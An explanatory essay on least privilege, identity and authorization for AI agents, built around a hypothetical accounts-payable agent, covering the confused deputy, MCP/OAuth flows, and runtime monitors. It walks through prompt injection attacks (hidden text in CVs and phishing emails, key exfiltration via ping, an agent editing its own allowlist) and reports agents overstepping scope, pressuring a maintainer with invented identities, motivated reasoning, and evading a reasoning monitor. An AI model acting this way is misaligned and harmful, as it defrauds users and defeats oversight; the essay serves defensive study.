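# Least privilege and persistent identity for AI agents that act through legitimate interfaces

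## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is complete. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a text file summarising what recent emails say about an event. That one-sentence request leads to an email search, several retrievals and a write to disk.

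Least privilege and persistent identity both limit what an AI agent can do with its access. Under least privilege, a program has only the permissions its job needs. A persistent identity is an identifier that stays with an agent across sessions and through every handover, so that a service can tell which agent is acting and on whose authority. Both matter most when nobody has broken in, because an agent with a valid credential can still send money to a thief by calling an approved tool in the approved format.

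### From a request to a payment

Consider a company whose accounts-payable agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up their invoices and pays them. Invoice 1042, from supplier S, is for 1,840 euros. A finance clerk tells the agent to pay everything due this week.

The model at the centre of the agent can only produce text. Without tools, it suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out (Granados, 2026). A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, to run a named function. Here the function might be `pay_invoice`, and the call would include an invoice number, an amount and the bank account that should receive the money. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives the call and either runs it or refuses.

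The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared format that lets a harness list the tools a service offers and call them. In July the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

Security engineers separate authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which decides whether to allow the request. The principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority the action happens. When the agent pays invoice 1042 over MCP, the steps are these:

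1. The harness contacts the payment service without a credential. The service turns it away with error 401 and points it to an authorization server, the program that issues credentials for that service. A browser window opens. The clerk signs in, which is authentication, and approves a list of permissions (scopes, in the jargon) such as reading invoices or making payments, which is authorization. The authorization server then gives the harness an access token, a digital credential that the payment service accepts as proof of permission.
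2. The clerk's instruction, the suppliers' emails, the invoice records and the descriptions of the tools all reach the model as text. The model produces the call to pay invoice 1042. Nobody authenticates or authorizes anything at this point.
3. The harness receives the call. It may apply rules of its own or show the clerk a confirmation prompt. Model Context Protocol's page on tools recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but does not require it. If the call goes ahead, the harness attaches the access token.
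4. The payment service authenticates the request by checking the token. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) lists the checks for a common signed format: a proper signature, an issuer the service expects, this service as the intended recipient, and an expiry time that has not passed. Then comes authorization. If the token lacks a scope that the payment needs, the service answers with error 403 and names the missing scope, and the harness can go back to the clerk to ask for it.
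5. The service passes the order on to a bank or an accounting database, which authenticates and authorizes in its own way. MCP leaves the method open, except that the service must not simply forward the token it received. Stack Overflow suggests exchanging it for a new one that identifies the client, the server and the resource. A service that uses one broad credential of its own instead leaves the bank unable to tell whose payment it is making.

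Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the harness to send the token with every request, so each payment is checked separately. But anyone who holds the token can use it, which is why Stack Overflow compares it to a car key. This arrangement is also optional. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026 and found that 40.55% exposed tools without authentication. Some of those are presumably harmless, since a server that only provides public documentation has little reason to authenticate its readers, though Stack Overflow regards such servers as a minority. When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the harness starts it as a subprocess, and the two do not authenticate each other. The server typically reads an API key from its environment, and the agent can then use whatever access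 that key grants.

Even with every check in place, the gap at step 2 remains. OAuth, the standard behind these tokens, can place some limits on individual operations. The July 2026 specification lets a service work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call, so a payment service could demand an extra permission for payments above 1,000 euros. But the scope does not record whether the account number came from the clerk or from a stranger's email. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security vendor Semgrep, slightly overstates OAuth's limits when it argues that the standard can settle whether a user may use a server but not whether one operation, set off by a particular prompt, should reach a particular resource.

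### Lists, guards and least privilege

After a service identifies who is making a request, it often checks an access control list, which specifies the principals that may use each file, record or function. The payment system's list might allow finance clerks to read invoices and make payments, but allow the sales team to do neither.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. The guard must check every access to every object. The protection mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because normal use doesn't include attempts at forbidden access and so won't reveal a hole. The mechanism often has to protect itself as well as the users, so that a program cannot rewrite the table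 of its own permissions.

A component that meets all of these demands is a reference monitor. It checks every access, the programs it checks cannot bypass or alter it, and it is small enough to verify. A payment service or a harness can contain one, but the model cannot serve as one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy, and that if a monitor correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. They also describe an attack on the coding agent Amp, which was able to edit its own settings file. Text planted by the attacker got Amp to add commands to the list that it could run automatically.

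Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. For the accounts-payable agent, the principle rules out access to payroll and the clerk's private mail, and the power to delete invoices. It cannot rule out the power to pay suppliers, which a thief would want but the agent needs to do its job.

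### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. To let the compiler save those statistics, the company gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in SYSX, the directory that also held the billing records.

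| File | Could the customer write to it? | Could the compiler write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own debugging file | Yes | Yes, on the customer's authority |
| (SYSX)STAT, the usage statistics | No | Yes, through its licence |
| (SYSX)BILL, the billing records | No | Yes, through its licence |

A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler held a licence for SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

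Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want a file in it. It could reject (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong only because Tymshare later granted the licence.

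Tymshare then added a system call for "switching hats" that let the compiler specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own. The request to open (SYSX)BILL would correctly fail under the customer's authority. Some applications soon needed to switch among more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and permits writing to it.

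He called the compiler a confused deputy, a term now used for any program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler worked for both the customer and Tymshare, with some authority from each, and could not keep the two authorities separate. The customer supplied only a file name, but the compiler's licence applied anyway because it was ambient authority, a term that Semgrep credits to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Ambient authority is permission that applies to everything a program does because of who it runs as, without the request naming it.

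### Instructions from strangers

Like the compiler in the confused deputy problem, an agent holds several sets of permissions, but it has more of them and cannot choose which set to act under. A harness that connects to a mail server, an invoice database and a payment service holds the permissions for all three at once. Semgrep notes that the model can call any of these tools, whatever text prompted the call.

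In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The name echoes SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the form's contents as data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison is misleading, because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises treating the attack as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection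 risks* quotes the agency's warning that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

Banning an agent from following any instructions it finds during a task would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is also outside text that changes what an agent does, and the agent cannot use the tool without it.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, apply Hardy's idea of two masters to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever file or tool description the agent last retrieved. The comparison may understate the problem, because Tymshare's compiler took only a file name from the customer, while an agent takes free text that can contain instructions to do anything the agent's tokens allow.

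*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and carried fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars. They offered the human reader a discount that was about to expire. They also contained an instruction for any agent reading the mailbox, written in white, one-pixel text and encoded in invisible characters. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has also found phishing emails that target people and AI assistants together.

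### Breaking the rules and staying within them

An exploit makes a system do something its rules forbid, whereas misuse of a legitimate interface involves only actions the rules permit. Christodorescu and colleagues document a case of each. In an attack on the DeepSeek chatbot, the model decoded a script from an uploaded text file, and the victim's browser ran it. The script then stole the token that kept the victim logged in. This was an exploit because a web page should never run code from an uploaded text file. An attack on the coding agent Claude Code used only steps that the rules allowed. Text hidden in a source file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside a `ping`, a routine network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly allowed `ping` without it.

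What counts as a violation changes with the rules. If someone takes `ping` off the list, the same act becomes a violation. Saltzer and Schroeder instead define an act as "unauthorized" if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not the system's constraints forbid it. They thought the biggest complication was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. The customer at Tymshare fits that description.

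Before the agent pays invoice 1042, an email arrives saying that supplier S's bank details have changed and giving a new account number. The email contains no hidden text or instructions to the agent. The agent calls `pay_invoice` with invoice 1042, 1,840 euros and the new account. The token is valid, its scope covers payments, the clerk is on the access list and the amount matches the invoice. The payment is correct if supplier S has changed banks, but the payment service would receive exactly the same request if a fraudster had written the email.

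## How legitimate-looking requests cause harm

The request to pay invoice 1042 into a new account is ambiguity exploitation if a fraudster is behind it. Ambiguity exploitation means getting a system to accept a harmful action because a request, an instruction or a permission can be read in more than one way. The term is not standard, and writers on AI agents have not settled on another. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* comes close when it says that an agent can "find and exploit ambiguities in the rules". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes literally.

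The established idea closest to ambiguity exploitation is the confused deputy. Hardy's compiler was misused because it asked to open a file without specifying whether it was using the customer's authority or Tymshare's. But a confused deputy always involves someone who lacks a permission and borrows it from a program that has it. Ambiguity exploitation also includes cases where everyone has the permissions they need. For example, the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers and the agent is allowed to pay them on the clerk's behalf, but the agent can still pay a bill that the clerk never meant to include.

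### Four ambiguities in one payment run

Suppose invoice 1042 includes a request at the bottom to settle invoice 1043 at the same time. The agent has to work out whose instruction this is. It can't ignore everything suppliers write. Supplier S may reasonably ask for a reference number on the transfer, and the agent should add it, but supplier S does not get to decide which invoices the company pays. If the agent mistakes the request for the company's instruction, its tool call will name invoice 1043 but not who wanted it paid.

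The security company Quarkslab demonstrated the problem with FailMed AI, a deliberately flawed medical assistant that looks up patient records through a tool. The developer's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, restricted it to the records of the logged-in patient. When patient 1 asked for patient 2's history, the model refused. Quarkslab then gave it a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden note claiming that the analysis required patient 2's full history, and the model fetched the record. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and Quarkslab gives no success rate, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would follow the same note.

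The clerk's instruction can also be ambiguous. "Pay everything due this week" might or might not cover an invoice that the warehouse disputes, or a second copy of invoice 1042 that supplier S sent under a new number after a delay. The clerk probably meant only bills that the company actually owes. A fraudster can exploit this ambiguity without any hidden text, by sending a bill for goods nobody ordered and dating it to fall due on Friday. An agent can also misapply the instruction when no fraudster is involved. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that machine-learning systems have long found "reward hacks", shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while violating what the designers intended. For example, an accounts-payable agent that can edit due dates could technically satisfy the instruction without paying anything, by moving every due date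 to next month.

Permissions are similarly loose. The clerk who approved the scope for making payments was thinking of supplier invoices, but the same token would probably also work for a deposit to a new supplier or a refund to a customer. The agent can't directly see what the clerk agreed to. It can see which calls succeed, and may conclude that any call that succeeds is allowed.

In one of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake, and didn't specify which systems were in scope. The model found a real company with the same name, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming that a reachable system with the right name must be part of the task. This break-in goes well beyond misuse of a legitimate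 interface, but an agent could make the same inference about a payment. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so clearer permissions seem to help, at least with that model.

Finally, the agent may not know who is asking, which can make it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Suppose the company adds the agent to its internal chat, where any employee can message it. A sales representative, who has no right to make payments, asks it to pay a supplier early. The agent attaches the clerk's token because it holds that token, and the payment service records the payment as the clerk's.

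Quarkslab's assistant had this flaw as well. Before Quarkslab tightened the system prompt, patient 1 could type another patient's number and read that person's records, because the tool accepted any number the model passed to it. The fix made the tool compare the requested number with the patient number in the logged-in session, which the model cannot change. With that check in place, the hidden note failed even under the original, weaker prompt, but only because the record belonged to another patient. If the assistant could also send email, a note with instructions to forward patient 1's own history to a stranger would pass the same check, because the tool doesn't verify whose instruction the agent is following.

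### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by requesting access to them. In March, Meta had launched an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on a user's account (Meta, 2026). The launch announcement listed password resets and changes to profile settings among the assistant's tasks, and Meta's product page adds changes to contact information. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

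By 31 May, instructions for abusing the assistant were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker requests a password reset for someone else's account, opens a chat with the assistant and tells it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password. Hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House.

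Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system did not properly check email addresses before sending password reset links. Users who could not log in could ask the tool to email them a link. The system should have confirmed that the address in the request matched the one on file for the account, but because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to whatever address the requester had supplied. An attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

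The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and put the number of people affected at 20,225. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives this as a minimum. But in its letter, Meta calls the Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners, and the total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason. Meta disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of potentially affected accounts authenticate again.

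Meta also maintains in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended". That is a fair description, and it is why the case matters for other agents. The assistant had permission to start a password reset, and someone asked for one in the proper form. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that companies had relied on support staff's judgement for much of their authorization and never wrote it into software, so that judgement was lost when an agent took over the job. It also argues that a support worker would have refused to reroute a celebrity's recovery email for a stranger, which is plausible for the White House account but less so for thousands of accounts with unknown owners. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts.

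Stack Overflow's sample fix rejects any request that does not come from a session where the account's owner has logged in. This would stop the thieves, but it would also turn away the people the tool was meant for, who needed help because they could not log in. Meta's planned fix suits account recovery better because the reset link could go only to the address on file, so the assistant would not need to verify who is asking. Owners who have lost access to that mailbox would still need another way to prove who they are.

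### Permitted steps that add up

Most of those resets would have looked like ordinary support work on their own. The pattern was visible only across accounts, where, as Stack Overflow notes, the same privileged action kept recurring for people with nothing in common. Meta's launch announcement for the assistant gives another example, in which a separate AI system for detecting account takeovers flagged an account after a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits. Meta observed that a human reviewer would find each of these changes harmless on its own.

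The accounts-payable agent can do damage in the same way. Suppose it is allowed to update supplier records and reply to emails, and the payment service requires an extra permission for any payment above 1,000 euros.

| First permitted step | Second permitted step | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Update supplier S's bank details from an email | Pay invoice 1042 to the account on file | 1,840 euros go to whoever wrote the email |
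| Pay 920 euros towards invoice 1042 | Pay another 920 euros towards it | 1,840 euros leave without the extra permission |
| Read what supplier S charges | Answer a question from a rival supplier | The rival learns supplier S's prices |

The case in the first row gets around a sensible precaution. A company worried about fraudulent emails might let the agent pay only the account on file, which would block a direct payment to a new account number. But once the agent has updated the account number on file, a payment to the new account complies with the rule. The service that checks the payment is right to approve it on the information it has, because the mistake happened one step earlier, possibly in a different system.

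Least privilege helps with some of these combinations. The company could remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and leave that job to a person, which eliminates the first row. The third row is harder to handle this way because an accounts-payable agent needs to read prices and answer suppliers. A control that catches that combination has to account for what the agent has already read, for instance by narrowing its permissions during the run. Banning whole sequences would also block honest work, since suppliers do change banks and then expect to be paid.

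### When the agent picks the convenient reading

In the Instagram case, outsiders exploited a gap. An agent can also interpret a request in a harmful way without an attacker, because that interpretation lets it finish the task. Suppose the bank rejects the payment for invoice 1042 because supplier S has closed its old account. The agent searches the mailbox, finds an unverified message with a different account number, and pays that account so that it can report the job done. Nobody has tried to trick the agent, and the message might be an honest one meant for another customer. A filter for malicious text would find nothing to remove, but requiring a person to confirm new bank details would guard against both fraud and this kind of mistake.

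The clearest evidence of such behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In July 2026 it was running agents on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests covered seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

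In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so an account name didn't reliably show which agent was acting.

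None of the agents escaped from its sandbox, the environment that isolated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI had not told the agents to use the internet only for downloading tools, or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The scope of the permission was therefore open to interpretation, at least as written.

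In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some others the agent had all the instructions it needed and still overstepped.

AISI cautioned in its August report that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It said its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It also could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

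A follow-up in October made the last of these caveats less reassuring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case in a simulation with no internet connection. In long runs, the software periodically summarises the model's earlier work. Shortly before the attack, the team edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with the task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

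After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the models had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of their errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The team thinks the models were biased towards completing the task, but acknowledges that this is difficult to establish. Much of the evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove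 their behaviour.

Such reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning on this incident and found that it would have missed the upload, because the model's arguments led it, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to an agent that pays invoices. Mitchell finds the AISI incident easy to explain: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The evidence from Järviniemi and colleagues also comes only from cybersecurity challenges. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour should be taken extremely seriously because agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful. The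 two views are compatible. An accounts-payable agent is not told to attack anyone, but it does have a task to finish and some freedom to interpret its permissions.

Newer models may be better in this respect. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, two later models from the same company. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

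## Why sorting agents into trusted and untrusted fails

The same agent can overstep in some runs and not in others, so a company can't reliably protect its payment system by admitting only agents it trusts. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. A "trusted" label would have been wrong for those nine, and excluding the agent to prevent them would also have blocked the other 34.

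### What a login establishes

Many access systems assume that once a party logs in, it will behave as expected until the session ends. The US standards agency NIST rejected this assumption in its 2020 guidance on zero trust, an approach to security in which no user or device gets access just for being on the company's network. NIST compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix freely with staff and aircrew in the boarding area. The checkpoint can't apply any more rules to them there.

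Sorting agents into trusted and untrusted worked fairly well for people. An employee works at human speed, can be fired, and usually has the same goals throughout the day. It also suited fixed programs. A nightly payroll job runs the same code every time, so engineers can review the code before giving it any permissions. There were always exceptions. Thieves steal passwords, and Tymshare's compiler destroyed billing records while running exactly as written.

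An agent's next action depends on what it has read since it logged in. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it might use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what the messages contain. The accounts-payable agent holds the same token before and after it reads a stranger's email, so the token can't reflect any change in what the agent may do next.

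*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who got past a company's firewall had relatively easy access to everything on the internal network. Google therefore stopped giving its internal network special privileges and at first trusted any device with a valid certificate instead. Google (2019) later described this way of sorting devices as too coarse, partly because it could not easily adjust access when a device's condition changed.

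The replacement was a set of trust tiers, which Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) describe in a follow-up also titled *BeyondCorp*. Software assigns each device a tier based on dozens of facts, such as whether its disk is encrypted, and each resource has a minimum tier. A laptop missing some minor updates might lose access to certain applications, one with a virus might reach only the services that can repair it, and a stolen one might reach nothing.

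Tiers are better than two categories, but these tiers describe the device, and a fully updated device can still run an agent that has just read a forged email. NIST's guidance goes further and calls for new checks during a session when, for example, someone behaves unusually. But systems that follow it still grant access session by session, and it allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". An agent could have read several hostile messages since that evaluation.

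### A score for each action

Shi and colleagues describe a "trust-authorization mismatch", in which an agent's permissions stay fixed while its reliability changes with what it reads. They sort more than 80 papers on attacks and defences by the stage of an agent's work they concern. In the belief stage, the agent forms a picture of the world from its instructions, documents and tool results. In the intention stage, it forms a plan of action. In the permission stage, the system allows or refuses the action. For example, when an email gives new bank details for supplier S, the agent believes the supplier has changed banks and intends to pay the new account, and the payment service permits the payment. Shi and colleagues found that existing defences concentrate on belief and intention and neglect permission.

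Their proposed rule compares trust with risk:

(trust in beliefs × trust in intent) ÷ risk of the action ≥ threshold

Trust in beliefs, which runs from 0 to 1, is the product of three scores: how reliable the sources are, how confident the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when it reasons through the question several times. Trust in intent is the trustworthiness of the tool multiplied by the safety of what it is likely to return, since a raw web page could contain another prompt injection. Risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. An irreversible payment therefore still counts as risky even if it reveals no secrets.

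The system has two thresholds. It runs an action that reaches the upper one, refuses one that falls below the lower one, and asks a person about anything in between. The table applies this rule to invoice 1042, with invented scores and thresholds of 1 and 2. Trust in beliefs is 0.6 because the agent relies partly on outside email, and trust in intent is 0.9 because it uses the company's own payment tool.

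| Proposed payment | Calculation | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the account on file | 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 | 1.35 | Ask the clerk |
| To the new account in the email | 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 | 0.6 | Refuse |

The rule gives different results for the same agent, token and tool, which a label on the agent cannot do. But it would give a genuine email from supplier S the same score as a forged one, because both come from outside the company, so the system would refuse to pay a supplier that really had changed banks. The score measures how weak the company's evidence is, not whether the email is genuine.

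The arithmetic also has odd effects. A request that scores 0.9 on all five trust components has a total trust of only 0.59, so the system refuses any action with a risk above that. And because trust can't exceed 1, an action with a risk above 0.5 can never reach a threshold of 2, however good the evidence. A company may well want a person to approve every payment to a new account, but it can require that directly, without a formula.

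In one of the two case studies in *SoK*, hidden text in a web advertisement instructs an agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.09 × 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5. But with a risk of 1.0, even a perfectly trustworthy request would score 1.0 and also fall short. Their system then asks the user to confirm the transfer, although their rule is to refuse when the ratio is this low.

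The other case concerns the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in agent. In December 2025 the agent reportedly caused apps such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Users had asked it to grab tickets or flash-sale goods, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps flagged it as a bot. The agent had permission to tap, and nothing limited its speed. Shi and colleagues give the plan a low trust score because the taps don't look human, and the resulting ratio of 0.2 is enough to block it. But one of the fixes they suggest is to add random delays so that the taps look human. That would raise the score, and perhaps help the agent avoid detection, while it carried on with the same task.

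They assigned all these scores by hand and did not test how often the rule makes the right decision. They present the framework as a way to organise research rather than a rigid guide, which seems the right way to read it.

### What the undecidability theorem proves

Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents even in principle. Their main support is a theorem that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt something outside a fixed set of permissions. The proof relies on the halting problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. The argument has four steps:

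1. Suppose that a perfect verifier exists. It examines any agent and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent with instructions to ignore everyone, simulate M running on w, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if M stops.
3. Give this agent to the verifier. The answer "unsafe" means that M stops, and "safe" means that it never does.
4. The verifier has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such verifier exists.

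No single method can vet every idealised agent with unlimited time and memory, but engineers can still be certain about particular agents. For example, an agent whose only tool reads invoices cannot delete anything. Limiting the length of a run also makes some checks possible in principle. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) points out that you can determine whether a program stops within 100 steps by trying every input it could read in that time. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this to be practical, so nobody can fully vet a capable agent in advance.

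Fixed permissions can still be useful, because a system can block an action without predicting it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. In the theorem's example, the harness can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, without determining whether M stops. Hamlen and colleagues make the same point about a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector, the part a computer reads when it starts up. No method can decide for every program whether it will ever break this rule, but a monitor can enforce it by stepping in just before the write.

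Shi and colleagues also argue that a check on one step can miss a plan that takes several. An agent might list the files on a machine, which looks harmless, and then delete them. The monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion. It is harder to catch a combination of steps that are each permitted, such as the two payments of 920 euros that avoid a limit of 1,000, but a monitor can also keep a record of earlier steps. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows both actions. Once the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state, in which it stops the program if it tries to send anything. A payment monitor could similarly add up what the agent has paid towards each invoice and apply the limit to the total.

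Schneider also proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, and any violation becomes apparent at a definite point in a single run. According to Basin's (2012) summary of the result, the sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether a run complies. A ban on paying certain accounts is a safety property, but a guarantee that every supplier eventually gets paid is not, because the payment could still come however long a supplier has waited.

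Rules about information flow also fall outside this class. Suppose the agent reads supplier S's prices and then answers a rival supplier. Whether the answer reveals the prices depends partly on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different, but the monitor can check only what the agent did write. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages to other suppliers after the agent has read a price list, but that rule would also block harmless replies.

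Even for safety properties, the monitor must be as tamper-proof as any reference monitor and able to stop the agent. The rule must also cover every way of doing what it forbids. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Claude Code's developers overlooked one of these when they let the agent run `ping` without approval.

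Neither Schneider's result nor the undecidability theorem helps decide which permitted actions are harmful, because both start from existing rules. If the rules let the agent pay supplier S and don't mention bank accounts, a perfect monitor will let it send 1,840 euros meant for S to a fraudster's account.

### Judging each action or granting less

Google's answer is to judge each action more closely. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a successor to BeyondCorp, and *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) announced that successor to the public in July. BeyondCorp decides whether a person on a particular device may use an application, whereas Beyond Zero would decide whether a person or an agent may perform a particular action on a particular piece of data.

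Fixed rules provide a minimum level of protection. An AI system called the reasoning engine adds to them by considering who the user is, what work they are assigned, what they have done recently and how sensitive the data is. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get approval from the data's owner. To avoid delays, the system works out much of this information in advance. A slower analysis can follow and cut off the user's access.

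Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an agent permitted to read sales reports. It tries to open a highly confidential strategy document in Google Drive. Under BeyondCorp this would succeed, because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid credentials. Under Beyond Zero, the engine detects that the employee works only on financial services accounts in the north-east, while the strategy and finance teams normally use the document. The employee has to confirm that the agent's request was intended, and then ask the document's owners for approval.

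The rule that triggers these challenges is that anyone who opens highly confidential data must have a matching work assignment. A conventional monitor could enforce this rule. In this example, the AI mainly supplies the facts the rule needs, by classifying documents and working out assignments from personnel and project records. This could be very useful, since few companies could label every document by hand, but a wrong label would lead to a wrong decision. Google had a similar problem with BeyondCorp. Osborn and colleagues report that typing errors in the equipment records could lock devices out.

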